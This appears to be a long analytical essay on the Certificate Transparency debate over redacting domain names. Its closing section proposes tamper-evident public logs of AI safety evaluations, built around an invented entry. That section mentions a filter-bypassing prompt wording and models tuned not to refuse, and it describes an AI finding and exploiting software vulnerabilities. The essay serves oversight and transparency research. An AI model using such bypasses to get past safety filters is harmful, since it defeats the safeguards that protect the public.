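Symantec proposed that CAs log full names by default and let each customer choose how much to hide. Sleevi objected that nobody outside the CA could check whether the customer had really chosen. A CA could say it logged full names by default and still design its order page so that most customers selected redaction. CT existed because CAs had failed to represent domain owners faithfully, and this rule would have again relied on CAs to represent them.

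The customer might also have no right to decide. Under the issuing rules of the time, someone could obtain a certificate by placing a file on a web server. A contractor who ran cdn.example.com could do that, but had no authority to choose the company's disclosure policy.

Ayer proposed that owners give permission in the DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue for a domain, called a CAA record (for Certification Authority Authorization). He wanted to add a new property to these records that would permit redaction:

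| Where the owner puts the permission | What a CA may log |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Full names only |
| internal.example.com | ?.internal.example.com or ?.?.internal.example.com |
| example.com | ?.example.com as well |

The CA would have to look up the record before redacting anything. Browsers would check only that the registered domain was visible. The owner's monitor would raise an alarm if an entry hid more than the owner's policy allowed. This would address Ayer's own criticism of option 3, because each owner could decide where in its domain it needed full names.

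Sleevi liked the idea. The owner would have to take a deliberate technical step, so a CA could not quietly steer customers into redaction. He still saw several problems with it:

- CAs did not yet have to obey CAA records, and some resisted them as anticompetitive. Entrust's published practices said that if a record did not list Entrust, its staff would verify the use of the domain name "despite the CAA record".
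- The search for a record starts at the full name and moves up, stopping at the first record it finds. A department that allowed redaction at foo.internal.example.com would override a ban at example.com.
- If an owner had no record at all, the search could continue up to .com, whose operator might publish a permission, perhaps under pressure from a government.

Ayer pointed out that the department's permission would apply only to its own names, so the company would at least know whom to ask. Requiring CAs to ignore any permission set above the registered domain would solve the problem of a permission set at .com.

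Outsiders would have more trouble checking compliance. At the time, CAs could rely on a domain check that was up to 39 months old, and an owner could add or remove a record at any time. A researcher who found no permission today could not prove that there had been none when the CA did its check. Kane York suggested that browsers look up the record themselves, but Sleevi answered that they could not retrieve such records reliably, and that the current record might not show what the owner had allowed earlier. He proposed instead that owners put a challenge value in the record and that CAs copy it into the precertificate. If an owner complained, the CA would have to prove that it had followed the rules. Ayer noted that outsiders could also compare CAs and look more closely at any CA with an unusually large share of redacted entries that had no matching permission.

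Opt-in through CAA was thus a workable way to handle consent, although it needed a new specification and even Google's own DNS services didn't yet support CAA records. But Sleevi had said early on that the drawbacks were not insurmountable, and he told Bowen that he was "extremely fond" of requiring such a record.

### Recourse: what happens when redaction goes wrong?

On 26 April Sleevi returned to the list with a problem that Chrome's CT team had been unable to solve. CAs would inevitably break any redaction policy, through error or malice, and he asked what an owner could then do. He described three situations in which the owner of example.com finds redacted entries and needs to know more:

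1. The owner has never permitted redaction, but a CA has logged ?.example.com anyway.
2. The owner has recently bought the domain from another company, Foo Corp, which had obtained many redacted certificates. Foo Corp followed all the rules. The new owner wants to know which of its servers somebody else could still impersonate.
3. The company permits redaction, but only for certificates that its certificate team manages. Someone else proves control of a web page and gets a redacted certificate. The team can't tell who ordered it or which server it is for.

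The owner could ask the CA to revoke the certificate. Laurie had suggested this early in the discussion, but Sleevi said revocation did not work in browsers or most other programs that make secure connections. An attacker might still be able to use a revoked certificate. Laurie asked how to deal with an over-redacted certificate without revocation. Sleevi replied that browser makers could punish the CA by withdrawing its right to redact or by no longer trusting it. This would discourage other CAs, but it would not tell the owner the hidden name. Withdrawing only the right to redact would also require every program that checked CT to have an up-to-date list of the CAs that had lost it.

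The alternative is to make the CA reveal the full certificate to the owner. Sleevi thought everyone agreed that owners should have this right, but he listed ways it could fail. A CA might have lost the certificate in a break-in or through bad record-keeping. It might go out of business, after which its agreements with browser makers could lapse. It could publish all the hidden names before it closed, but if the names needed protection for security reasons, publishing them would cause a security incident for its customers. A CA might also refuse to reveal the certificate. Only browser makers could punish it, and they might not all agree that the refusal was serious enough.

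A right to see hidden names would also help attackers. Someone who briefly took over a company's web server could ask the CA to reveal every redacted certificate for the domain, and so learn the names of the company's private servers. Sleevi described a subtler case. Foo Corp, which owns example.net, buys Bar Corp, which owns example.com. It moves Bar Corp's systems to its own domain, so internal.corp.example.com becomes internal.corp.example.net. Later it lets example.com expire. A stranger registers the domain, truthfully claims to own it, and asks for the old certificates, whose names describe a network that Foo Corp still uses.

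A CA must decide how much proof of ownership to demand. Attackers will pass a check that asks only for control of a web page, but a rightful owner who has never dealt with the CA may be unable to provide the extra paperwork it requires from its own customers. Waiting a month before answering gives a company time to regain control of a hijacked server, but also gives an impostor another month with a fraudulent certificate.

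Tom Ritter replied within hours that more cryptography might help. He proposed encrypting the hidden label to the owner, as Adam Langley had suggested, and adding a hash so the owner could check that the decrypted label was the real one. The owner could then read the entry even if the CA had closed or refused to cooperate, and an attacker would have to steal the owner's key to read it. However, owners would have to sign DNS records throughout their domain, which Ritter admitted was a lot to ask. A new owner without the previous owner's key would still be unable to read the entry.

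Supporters of redaction offered a procedural answer the following year. Writing for Entrust, Hall (2017) drafted a rule in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* that would require any CA using redaction to publish an email address, a telephone number and a process for inquiries. A domain owner who saw a strange log entry would prove control of the domain and ask the CA for information or revocation. The CA would notify the customer who had ordered the certificate and, if the customer objected, settle the dispute.

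Opponents answered on the wiki page that letting the customer block a request gets the balance wrong, because the customer may be an impostor who would object to telling the victim anything. If the customer can't block the request, attackers can use the process to collect private names. An earlier version of the page, in the edit history of Mozilla's wiki, included the objection that revealing names on request undermined the reasons for hiding them. Hall's text left the decision to each CA, even though that CA might have wrongly issued the certificate.

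Supporters also pointed out that even without redaction, an owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate for www.example.com in a log must contact the CA and hope for a helpful response. Bowen had complained in 2016 that the issuing rules did not oblige CAs to give owners copies of certificates or revoke them at an owner's request. But an owner who can read the full name knows which server is at risk, can ask the people who run it whether they ordered the certificate, and can show the evidence to browser makers. If the log shows only ?.example.com, the owner needs the CA's help even to find out whether there is a problem.

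### Chrome's decision

Sleevi (2016) announced in *Name Redaction* on 24 May 2016 that Chrome would not accept redacted certificates. One narrow reason was that the version of CT then in use did not allow redaction, so a CA that signed a precertificate with a hidden label was publicly promising to issue an invalid certificate. Chrome would treat this as misissuance if the CA submitted the precertificate to a log that Chrome trusted.

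He added that even if the second version of CT specified how to redact names, Chrome was unlikely to accept redaction until somebody had meaningfully addressed the concerns from April. But he said this was not "a rejection of redaction outright", and that Google could revisit the question if a solution balanced the needs of owners and the public.

Salz said the conclusion had seemed "pre-ordained" from the start. Sleevi thought this was too cynical. Both views have some merit. Sleevi had been sceptical throughout, and he left supporters with a problem that his own team had failed to solve. But he had also spent weeks working through Ayer's proposal, and he told supporters exactly which objections they would have to meet.

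### The standards group

The IETF group removed label redaction from the draft of CT's second version, and Stradling and Messeri continued work on it in a separate draft. The group also removed name-constrained intermediates, the other method for keeping names out of the logs, from the main draft.

In November 2016 the group was discussing whether to adopt the separate draft. Tarah Wheeler of Symantec wanted neutral experts to advise the group. In *Call for adoption*, Bowen (2016) asked how that would fit with the IETF's practice of deciding by rough consensus, and noted that he and others had already supplied use cases.

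A few days later Bowen, who had defended redaction at length in April, opposed adopting the draft. He wrote that the group's subject was "transparency not translucency" and that a log should show owners the whole certificate. Websites and applications could already require CT for their connections, and he thought this requirement would protect them less if a redacted entry satisfied it. He believed the main reason for the draft was that a browser maker might make CT compulsory, which he considered a policy matter outside the IETF's role. He said explicitly that opposing the draft did not imply support for compulsory logging.

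Paul Wouters, answering as chair, disagreed that the subject was outside the group's scope. Under its charter, the group was to consider privacy, including the use of CT inside companies, and it could work on redaction if redaction affected whether people deployed CT. He argued that including redaction in the standard would let each log decide whether to support it. His reading of the charter was fair, but giving logs this choice would have had little practical effect on the public web. In April, Sleevi had told Bowen that Chrome could implement every technical part of the new standard and still reject redacted certificates as a matter of policy.

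In February 2017 the group considered a different proposal, which would have let a log suppress an entry after publishing it and record a reason for doing so. Several participants objected that once the entry was gone, nobody could check whether the reason was true. *How to redact an entry* (2017) reports that the proposal also met strong resistance because suppression would weaken the guarantees that the log's hash tree provides.

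On 3 November 2017, Hall sent a message that tried to restart work on label redaction. He wrote that Entrust, Secom, Comodo and other CAs would ask the IETF to finish the technical specification, while CAs dealt with recourse separately. He argued that the alternatives were impractical for many companies because contractors and suppliers would have to install a company's private root, unlogged certificates would produce browser warnings that users would learn to ignore, and wildcard certificates might lead to one key on hundreds of servers. He also expected cars, cameras and baby monitors to need public certificates with private names.

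The coalition was weaker than it sounded. Stradling, who worked for Comodo, clarified three days later that his draft had expired and that he would resume work on it only if others helped and there was progress on the concerns Google had raised the year before. Mill reported that two large US government bodies, the General Services Administration and the Department of Defense, were planning a publicly trusted root and would log every certificate without asking for redaction. This weakens the claim that large organisations in general needed redaction, although one government project doesn't show that companies could do the same.

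Another participant suggested that redaction would be useful if CAs ever logged email certificates, which contain names and addresses. Sleevi replied that other transparency systems, such as CONIKS, a design from Princeton, could protect personal data better. He was willing to combine transparency with privacy, but did not think hiding parts of CT entries was the right way to do it.

The IETF published the second version of CT in December 2021 as RFC 9162. This version has no mechanism for redacting domain names. Its security section warns that people can use logs to discover names that would otherwise be hard to find, and that some of those names could help an attacker choose a target.

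## Symantec's redacted certificates and the alternatives domain owners use

Symantec offered redaction to its customers in 2016 without waiting for the standards group or Chrome. Chrome rejected the certificates, and many of the owners who had chosen redaction had no private names to protect. Owners with private names used other methods, each with a drawback.

### A separate log for redacted names

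Ayer recounts that in October 2015 Google caught Symantec issuing "test" certificates for google.com and 75 other domains without the owners' approval. This misissuance led to Symantec's deadline of 1 June 2016, which applied to all of the company's brands but not to certificates already in use.

In *Symantec claim*, Stradling (2016) complained that an email from Symantec made it sound as if every CA faced the same deadline. Sleevi confirmed that only Symantec and the Chinese CA CNNIC had to log all new certificates for Chrome to trust them. Until Google extended the rule, a domain owner who wanted to keep names private could buy certificates from another CA, and Bowen was sure many had done so.

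Symantec logged full names by default, but customers could choose to publish only the registered domain. The company sent the redacted precertificates to Deneb, a log it ran for this purpose. Sanjay Modi of Symantec told the Chrome list that the company had set up a separate log because others were still reviewing redaction. Chrome did not trust Deneb, so SCTs from Deneb did not help a certificate meet Chrome's requirements.

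Outsiders could read Deneb, but at first they could not verify its signed roots, which requires the log's public key. A week after the deadline, Graham Edgecombe asked where he could find the key, and Symantec pointed him to a page that contained only a hash of it. Symantec had added the key itself by 17 June.

### How entries got out of Deneb

On 3 June Ayer pointed out on the Chrome list that two logs trusted by Chrome already contained a redacted Symantec precertificate. Modi replied that Symantec sent such precertificates only to Deneb, and that what others did with them was "beyond our control".

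Both statements could be true. Symantec had signed the redacted precertificates with its ordinary keys, so any log that recognised its roots would accept them. Bowen explained that anyone could download an entry from one log and submit it to another, as he had done several times with certificates from his own CA.

The copies were redacted too, so they did not reveal any hidden labels. But they were now in logs that Chrome trusted, and under Sleevi's ruling they counted as misissuance if the CA had submitted them. Ayer objected that logs do not record who submitted each entry, so nobody could verify a CA's denial that it had done so.

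Sleevi agreed that his public wording had been ambiguous. He had wanted Symantec to make the signatures useless outside its own log, and he described three ways to do so:

- The log could replace the CA's signature with random data before publishing the entry. Browsers would still accept the SCT, because a log signs the body of the certificate and not the CA's signature. However, the entry would no longer prove that the CA had approved it.
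- The CA could sign redacted entries with a special key that other logs did not recognise. This would preserve the proof but depart further from the CT standard.
- The CA could create a whole second set of root and intermediate certificates just for redacted entries. This would comply with the standard, but only by exploiting a known weakness in how CT records intermediates.

Bowen suggested a simpler fix, a new type of signed file that nobody could mistake for a certificate. Any of these fixes would have kept the redacted entries in Deneb, but the names themselves could still have leaked in another way.

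The final certificate contains the full domain name, and every visitor to the server receives it. Google's web crawler, for example, submitted certificates it came across to the logs. Mozilla's wiki page on redaction points to a public list of redacted precertificates, and somebody had already logged the equivalent full certificate for some of them. Opponents of redaction concluded on that page that redaction was not a security control, because it worked only until somebody outside saw the certificate. That may take a long time for a server behind a firewall, but not for a public website.

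### Public websites that hid their names

Chrome began enforcing the Symantec rule in version 53. Chase Bank had ordered a redacted certificate for choosemyreward.chase.com, a public site for its customers, so visitors then got a full-page warning that their connection was not private. United Airlines had made the same mistake but replaced its certificates before the new version reached most users. Ayer searched the logs and found redacted certificates for other sites that were probably public, including some at Amazon, FedEx, Goldman Sachs, Mitsubishi and Siemens.

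He partly blamed Symantec's documentation. Symantec recommended full names for public sites but described the alternative as publishing "only root domain names", which may have sounded safer. Later in the document, Symantec wrote that browsers "may" show warnings, although Chrome was certain to show one.

These cases support the prediction that companies would redact by habit. Large companies chose redaction even though it was not the default and it broke their sites in the most popular browser. If Chrome had accepted the certificates, the companies would have had even less reason to notice the mistake. However, Ayer, whose company runs a log-monitoring service, gave examples and not a total, so we can't tell from them what share of Symantec's redacted certificates were for public sites. Clearer instructions might also have prevented some of the mistakes.

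### When logging became compulsory

From January 2015, Chrome required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the owner's legal identity. An unlogged one still worked but lost its special status in the browser. In October 2016, *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) extended the requirement to every public certificate issued from October 2017 and invited anyone with unmet needs to explain them to the IETF within three months. Bowen understood this to mean that CAs had to say why a customer needed a name hidden, not just that the customer wanted it hidden.

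Google later postponed the date, partly, according to Mozilla's wiki page, to give companies more flexible exemptions for their own devices. The rule finally applied to certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Other browser makers followed:

| Browser | Certificates that need SCTs | What administrators can exempt on devices they manage |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Issued after 30 April 2018 | Domains and, under some conditions, keys of CAs or servers |
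| Safari | Issued from 15 October 2018 | Domains and certificates |
| Firefox | All those from CAs in Mozilla's root programme, since version 135 on desktop and 145 on Android | Domains and certificates |

DigiCert (2018) reported Apple's starting date, and Ivanti's *Certificate Transparency Payload* describes the exemption for Apple devices. The Firefox dates come from Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

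*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) lists the same required number of SCTs for Firefox, Safari and Brave as for Chrome. Apple introduced the third SCT for longer-lived certificates in April 2021. Chrome followed a year later, when it also stopped requiring that one SCT come from a Google log, a change announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022).

Enforcement has some gaps. Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox stop checking if their list of trusted logs is more than 70 days old. A user also reported that Firefox 145 for Android loaded a test site that sent no SCTs, though Mozilla had not confirmed the fault.

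Treitz knew of no browser or log that had adopted the second version of CT. Redaction would therefore have had little effect on the public web even if the IETF had left it in that version.

### Wildcards, private CAs and other substitutes

Google Chrome's guide for site operators rules out any method of hiding names in public certificates, and lists wildcard certificates and settings for managed devices as alternatives. A certificate for *.internal.example.com covers mail.internal.example.com and wiki.internal.example.com, but not build.lab.internal.example.com, because the asterisk stands for exactly one label. Entrust pointed out that a certificate for *.example.com would keep the word "topsecret" private, but one for *.topsecret.example.com would publish it.

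An owner whose servers have long names may therefore have to rename them. The other drawback is the shared key that had worried supporters of redaction. A company can buy several identical wildcard certificates with different keys, so that it has to replace only one if a key is stolen. But the stolen key still works for all the names until its certificate expires or browsers stop accepting it.

Wildcard certificates work fairly well for a product launch. Opponents of redaction suggested on Mozilla's wiki page that a company test the new service under a wildcard and buy a certificate with the full name after announcing the product. The name then has to stay secret for only a few months, and few servers have to share the key.

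A private CA hides more because public logs do not accept its certificates, so strangers cannot find them there. Browsers do not require SCTs for these certificates. The *Certificate Transparency* page in the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, recommends a private CA for names that only one organisation uses. It adds that companies can pay a commercial CA to run a private one for them, which may be safer than running it themselves. The company still has to install the private root on every device.

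Chrome's engineers wanted makers of cameras and other connected devices to use private roots in any case. Many of these devices never receive updates, and their makers had previously slowed the replacement of outdated cryptography in public certificates. This was a sound reason to keep the devices out of the public system, but with a private root, a customer who opened a camera's web page in an ordinary browser would see a warning.

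For about ten years owners had a third option, which was to ask a public CA not to log the certificate and to configure the company's browsers to accept it anyway. Bowen (2017), in *CT Enforcement logic on Chrome*, found several problems with this:

- The setting did not work in Chrome on iPhones or in the component that Android apps use to display web pages.
- Google's own console for managing Chrome did not offer it.
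- A large company might have to list hundreds or thousands of domains.

Bowen asked for a way to exempt every certificate issued under a particular key. Sleevi replied that Google had deliberately left this out. Google later added it, but with conditions that tie each exemption to one organisation. For instance, the organisation name in the server's certificate must match the one in the CA's certificate.

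Chrome's rule that CAs log every precertificate ended this option in June 2026. Chrome had already ruled out a related option in 2016. Doug Beattie of the CA GlobalSign asked whether logging a name-constrained intermediate would be enough, and Sleevi said that Chrome would treat the certificates issued under it as unlogged.

The simplest method is to choose names that don't indicate a server's purpose. If a company calls its payment server k7.example.com, the log still shows that the server exists but not what it does. Staff then have to remember a meaningless name, and renaming an existing server involves the work that Symantec's customers had wanted to avoid.

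### What strangers learned from the logs

Nobody in the 2016 debate had produced an example of an attacker using a logged name. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, tested whether anyone was watching the logs. They created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names that a stranger could not have guessed, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. They ran the DNS server for these names, so they could see each attempt to look one up. They also gave each subdomain its own address in IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, which has too many addresses for anyone to scan them all.

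The first lookup came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after a certificate appeared in a log. For nine of the 11 names, somebody connected to the web server within roughly one to two hours. One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports (the numbered entry points to a server's programs) on the researchers' two machines. None of the scanners identified themselves, which academic and industrial researchers normally do.

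This shows that people were monitoring the logs closely in 2018, before most browsers required logging, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Many of the lookups came from large cloud companies' networks, and at least one regular visitor belonged to a firm that sells information about internet threats. No scanner sent anything to the IPv6 addresses. The experiment had no servers with real weaknesses, so it could not measure how many lookups would have led to a break-in.

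The same researchers used the logs to discover names that were not in them. They took common labels from logged certificates, combined them with known domains to make 210.7 million candidate names, and queried DNS to find which ones existed. Some domains answer every query, so the researchers repeated the test with random labels and subtracted the results. About 18.8 million new names remained, and a large public collection of DNS names contained only 1.1 million of them. Redaction would have given an owner little protection against this, because an attacker can learn the common labels from other companies' entries.

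Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, looked for personal and commercial information instead. They searched the names in nearly all known certificates, from the logs and from internet scans, for common American surnames and given names, then examined the domains with the most matches by hand. They found:

- over 130,000 usernames on seven websites that had obtained a separate certificate for each user;
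- 5,861 email addresses of customers of an IBM database service, which had turned the addresses into subdomains;
- the names of 376 people who sold boots for a multi-level marketing company;
- more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security product.

They also found a certificate that revealed Discovery's work on an application for Samsung televisions eight months before its release. They could use the certificates' dates to plot how quickly some websites were gaining users.

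Most of the people on these lists had not chosen the server names and may never have heard of CT. A company exposed them through its naming scheme, and they can't have the entries removed. The Chrome debate had mostly treated private names as something companies wanted to protect for their own benefit, and it did not consider these people.

Logging full names also protected users from phishing. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs for imitations of well-known sites and found over 126,000 potential phishing domains. One was appleid.apple.com-7etr6eti.gq, whose registered domain is only com-7etr6eti.gq. If CAs had redacted the labels before it, the entry would have read ?.?.com-7etr6eti.gq, and a search for "apple" would have missed it. Phishers can also hide a label with a wildcard certificate, but a wildcard covers only one label.

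Wildcards could have prevented most of the leaks that Roberts and Levin found. A single certificate for *.altervista.org, the largest of the seven websites, would cover all its users' pages without naming anyone, as long as the site did not put "www" in front of the username. The Microsoft product used names such as bryantstrattoncollege-my.sharepoint.com.us2.cas.ms, and replacing the first part with an asterisk would have hidden the customer. Since one company ran all the servers in each case, sharing a key would have added little risk. Discovery's names were harder to protect because a wildcard in foodnetwork.com.staging-images.i.dsc.tv could hide "foodnetwork" but not the words that identify a test server.

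Roberts and Levin could not tell whether administrators had known that the logs were public and permanent. An administrator who did know could usually keep a private name out of them with a wildcard certificate or a private CA. The exceptions were mainly organisations that could neither share keys between servers nor install a root certificate on their visitors' devices, such as the operators of Bowen's shared networks. Neither study measured how many organisations were in this position, or what the others spent on renaming servers and managing root certificates.

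## What an AI safety log entry would contain, and what developers want to withhold

An AI safety log would have the same tamper-evident structure as a certificate log. A developer would add an entry whenever it finished a safety evaluation, decided whether to release a model, or investigated an incident. Laurie and colleagues noted in the second version of CT that the mechanism could log any kind of data if someone sets criteria for what the log accepts. For certificates, the criterion is a chain of signatures leading to a trusted CA. AI developers have no equivalent because nobody has agreed on what a safety record must contain or who may sign one.

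### What exists so far

As of late 2026, no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) appears to run a public append-only log of its safety records. Researchers have proposed such logs and built some of their components.

The general idea dates to at least 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended audit trails for AI, which are traceable logs of how a system operates and perhaps of how its makers designed and tested it. The paper called them "not yet a mature mechanism". Much of the later work covers what AI systems do in use. *Right to History* (2026) applies the CT model to the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that keeps tamper-evident records of individual policy decisions, but the software has no public service through which outsiders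 could compare what they see.

Other proposals come closer to recording a developer's safety decisions. Reilly has submitted a draft to the IETF that proposes an append-only register of the AI systems an organisation uses. Reilly argues that organisations now describe their systems in spreadsheets and questionnaires, and cannot show that these documents existed before an incident. The proposed register includes a record in which the organisation attests that the register is complete. *Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers publish a hash of each model they deploy and make an unalterable record of the tests behind the model's safety report. They would reveal the model and the transcripts later, on a schedule fixed in advance.

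*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype of one part. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and an auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Under the design, this statement is then published in a transparency log, while the model and the questions stay secret. The team tried the prototype on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose files are public, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

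Newer chips have removed most of that overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model from the previous year, in an enclave on a graphics chip. They reported that the enclave added under 5% to the computing required. They used private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The results went to the participants and not to a public log.

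The frontier developer Anthropic has also published something resembling a few log entries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes security flaws that a new Anthropic model had found in other people's software. For some flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a hash and promised to reveal the details later. But the hashes are in a blog post that Anthropic can edit, so a reader without an earlier copy could not tell if one had disappeared.

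Developers sometimes change published safety documents without notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In nine cases, a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Anthropic published a list of changes to one compliance document but withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list. Zhu stored a hash of every file, which gives outsiders a partial substitute for a log. The collection covers only what developers chose to publish, and Zhu could not recover three known versions.

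### An invented entry

The following entry is invented, as are the developer (Larkfield), its model and the test. It records an evaluation of a dangerous capability before a release.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Larkfield 3, release candidate 2, with a hash of the model's files |
| Date | 4 May 2026 |
| Evaluation and version | Virus Laboratory Troubleshooting Test, version 2.1 |
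| Threshold | 60% correct, the average score of expert virologists. Larkfield has promised to add special safeguards before releasing any model that reaches it |
| Result | 114 of 200 questions correct (57%) |
| Decision | Release with standard safeguards |
| Signatory | Larkfield's head of safety |
| Test questions | 200 questions with reference answers |
| Transcripts | 1,000 replies, five for each question, with marks |
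| Methods used to draw out the capability | A copy of the model trained not to refuse, prompts written by specialists, a search tool, and five attempts per question from which the model picks one |
| Weaknesses found | A way of wording requests that got past the release version's safety filter in 3 of 50 attempts |

Most of these fields appear in some form in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist also includes the uncertainty in the result and any disagreement about what the result means.

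The methods field matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not try hard enough. A model may refuse a question or answer it badly even though a better prompt would have produced a correct answer.

Larkfield's result is also close to the threshold. Six more correct answers would have triggered the special safeguards. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true ability could easily be above 60%. A reader who saw only "below threshold" would not know how close or uncertain the result was.

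Developers already reserve the right to leave out some of this information. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for releasing a model, but says it may redact or summarise them "to protect intellectual property or safety". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes that the law require developers to publish their frameworks, with "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information", and to summarise their tests and results.

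### Details that could help someone cause harm

The case for withholding details is strongest in biology. Larkfield's questions and reference answers would amount to a guide to fixing failed experiments with viruses. The transcripts would add a thousand pieces of advice, and the marks would show the reader which ones to trust. Anyone with access to the released model could try the wording in the weaknesses field.

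McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish much more about these tests, but accept that some details could help people misuse AI. They recommend that the developer omit such details from the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Their support for withholding some details is stronger evidence that it is needed than a developer's own claim, because their standard is meant to get more information published.

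Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, software maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws that the model had found. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack the next morning. A transcript of such a session would contain the attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public record of AI agent failures across the field, leaves out new attack code even though it has no model of its own to protect.

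The argument from harm applies to the questions, the transcripts and the weaknesses, but not necessarily to every part of them. McCaslin and colleagues ask for one example question with the model's response, and a developer can usually find a harmless one. Larkfield could also report, without giving the wording, that it had found a way past the filter that worked in 3 of 50 attempts.

The argument is weaker for the methods. Carlini and colleagues described theirs in detail. They put a program on an isolated computer and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. They had it rate each of the program's files from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then ran separate copies on different files, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. A month later, *Measuring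 LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained how Anthropic measures a model's ability to turn flaws into attacks. At Larkfield, the search tool and the five attempts seem equally safe to publish. The specialists' prompts might not be, if they contain expert knowledge about viruses or would also work on the released model.

Withholding is hardest to justify for the threshold, result and decision, because developers already publish them. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced working attacks on part of the Firefox browser 181 times, while the previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten chemical and biological evaluations in the safety report for Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison. According to The Next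 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant help to people seeking weapons but do not meet its threshold for novel weapons.

These examples show that developers consider many results safe to publish, but not that all results are safe to publish, since developers choose which ones to release and may withhold the most alarming.

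### What a result reveals by itself

A result can be informative even without the details behind it. McCaslin and colleagues mention attention hazards, which arise when a report draws malicious people to something they might have overlooked. Such people would learn which model to try from a high score on Larkfield's virus test. Carlini and colleagues announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers learned from this that a search of that software with a good enough model would succeed.

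A short description of a flaw can also narrow an attacker's search for it. Carlini and colleagues withheld the name of one faulty program but said that it runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language (one designed to prevent a common class of errors). They also said that the flaw was in an operation that the language's protections do not cover. An attacker with a capable model could start with the few programs that fit. The team presumably thought the risk acceptable, and it did not publish the attack.

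Results can also reveal business plans. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report includes a score for an unreleased system called only "Model 2". On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The blogger suggests that Anthropic might not have released it because it was specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous. Competitors could draw the same conclusions. Anthropic published the score anyway, so it evidently did not think this kind of leak was enough reason to withhold a result.

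### Trade secrets and unreleased models

A frontier model is expensive to train, and anyone who obtained its files could run it without paying for the training. Trask and colleagues explain that developers therefore rarely give outside evaluators a copy. The methods field could also be valuable to competitors, since a technique that draws out a model's knowledge of viruses may improve its answers on other subjects.

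The Gemini pilot shows how hard it is to work around these secrets. The enclave's software was supposed to check that any hidden code used only approved functions and could not send data out. But Google's model depended on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could check all of it this way. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's statements. AVERI, the institute that ran part of the evaluation, knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. The participants wanted to cooperate, so the difficulty was probably genuine.

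Most of what developers keep secret would not need to appear in a log entry. Larkfield's entry contains a hash of the model's files, and nobody can recover a large model from a hash. The entry needs to describe the methods well enough for a specialist to judge the effort, but Larkfield could leave out its prompts and code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information of this kind, so that they could check it without publishing it.

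Larkfield might also want to conceal an unreleased model's name, and it could use a code name, as Anthropic did with Model 2. It would have to link the code name to the product at release so that readers could tell which evaluation belonged to which product. Competitors might still infer from the words "release candidate 2" that a launch was near.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide the threshold, result or decision. Larkfield made a public promise about what it would do at 60%, and nobody can hold it to that promise without those fields. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years before the drug was withdrawn. A company in that position would find the data commercially sensitive because it raised concerns about the drug, which is also why patients needed it. The signatory's job title reveals nothing of commercial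 value, and Larkfield could omit the person's name if it feared harassment.

### Tests that lose their value once published

If a model has seen a test's questions during training, its score partly measures memory. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 500 programming problems that developers had used to compare their models. In each problem, the model must fix a real fault in a public software project, and the correct fix is also public.

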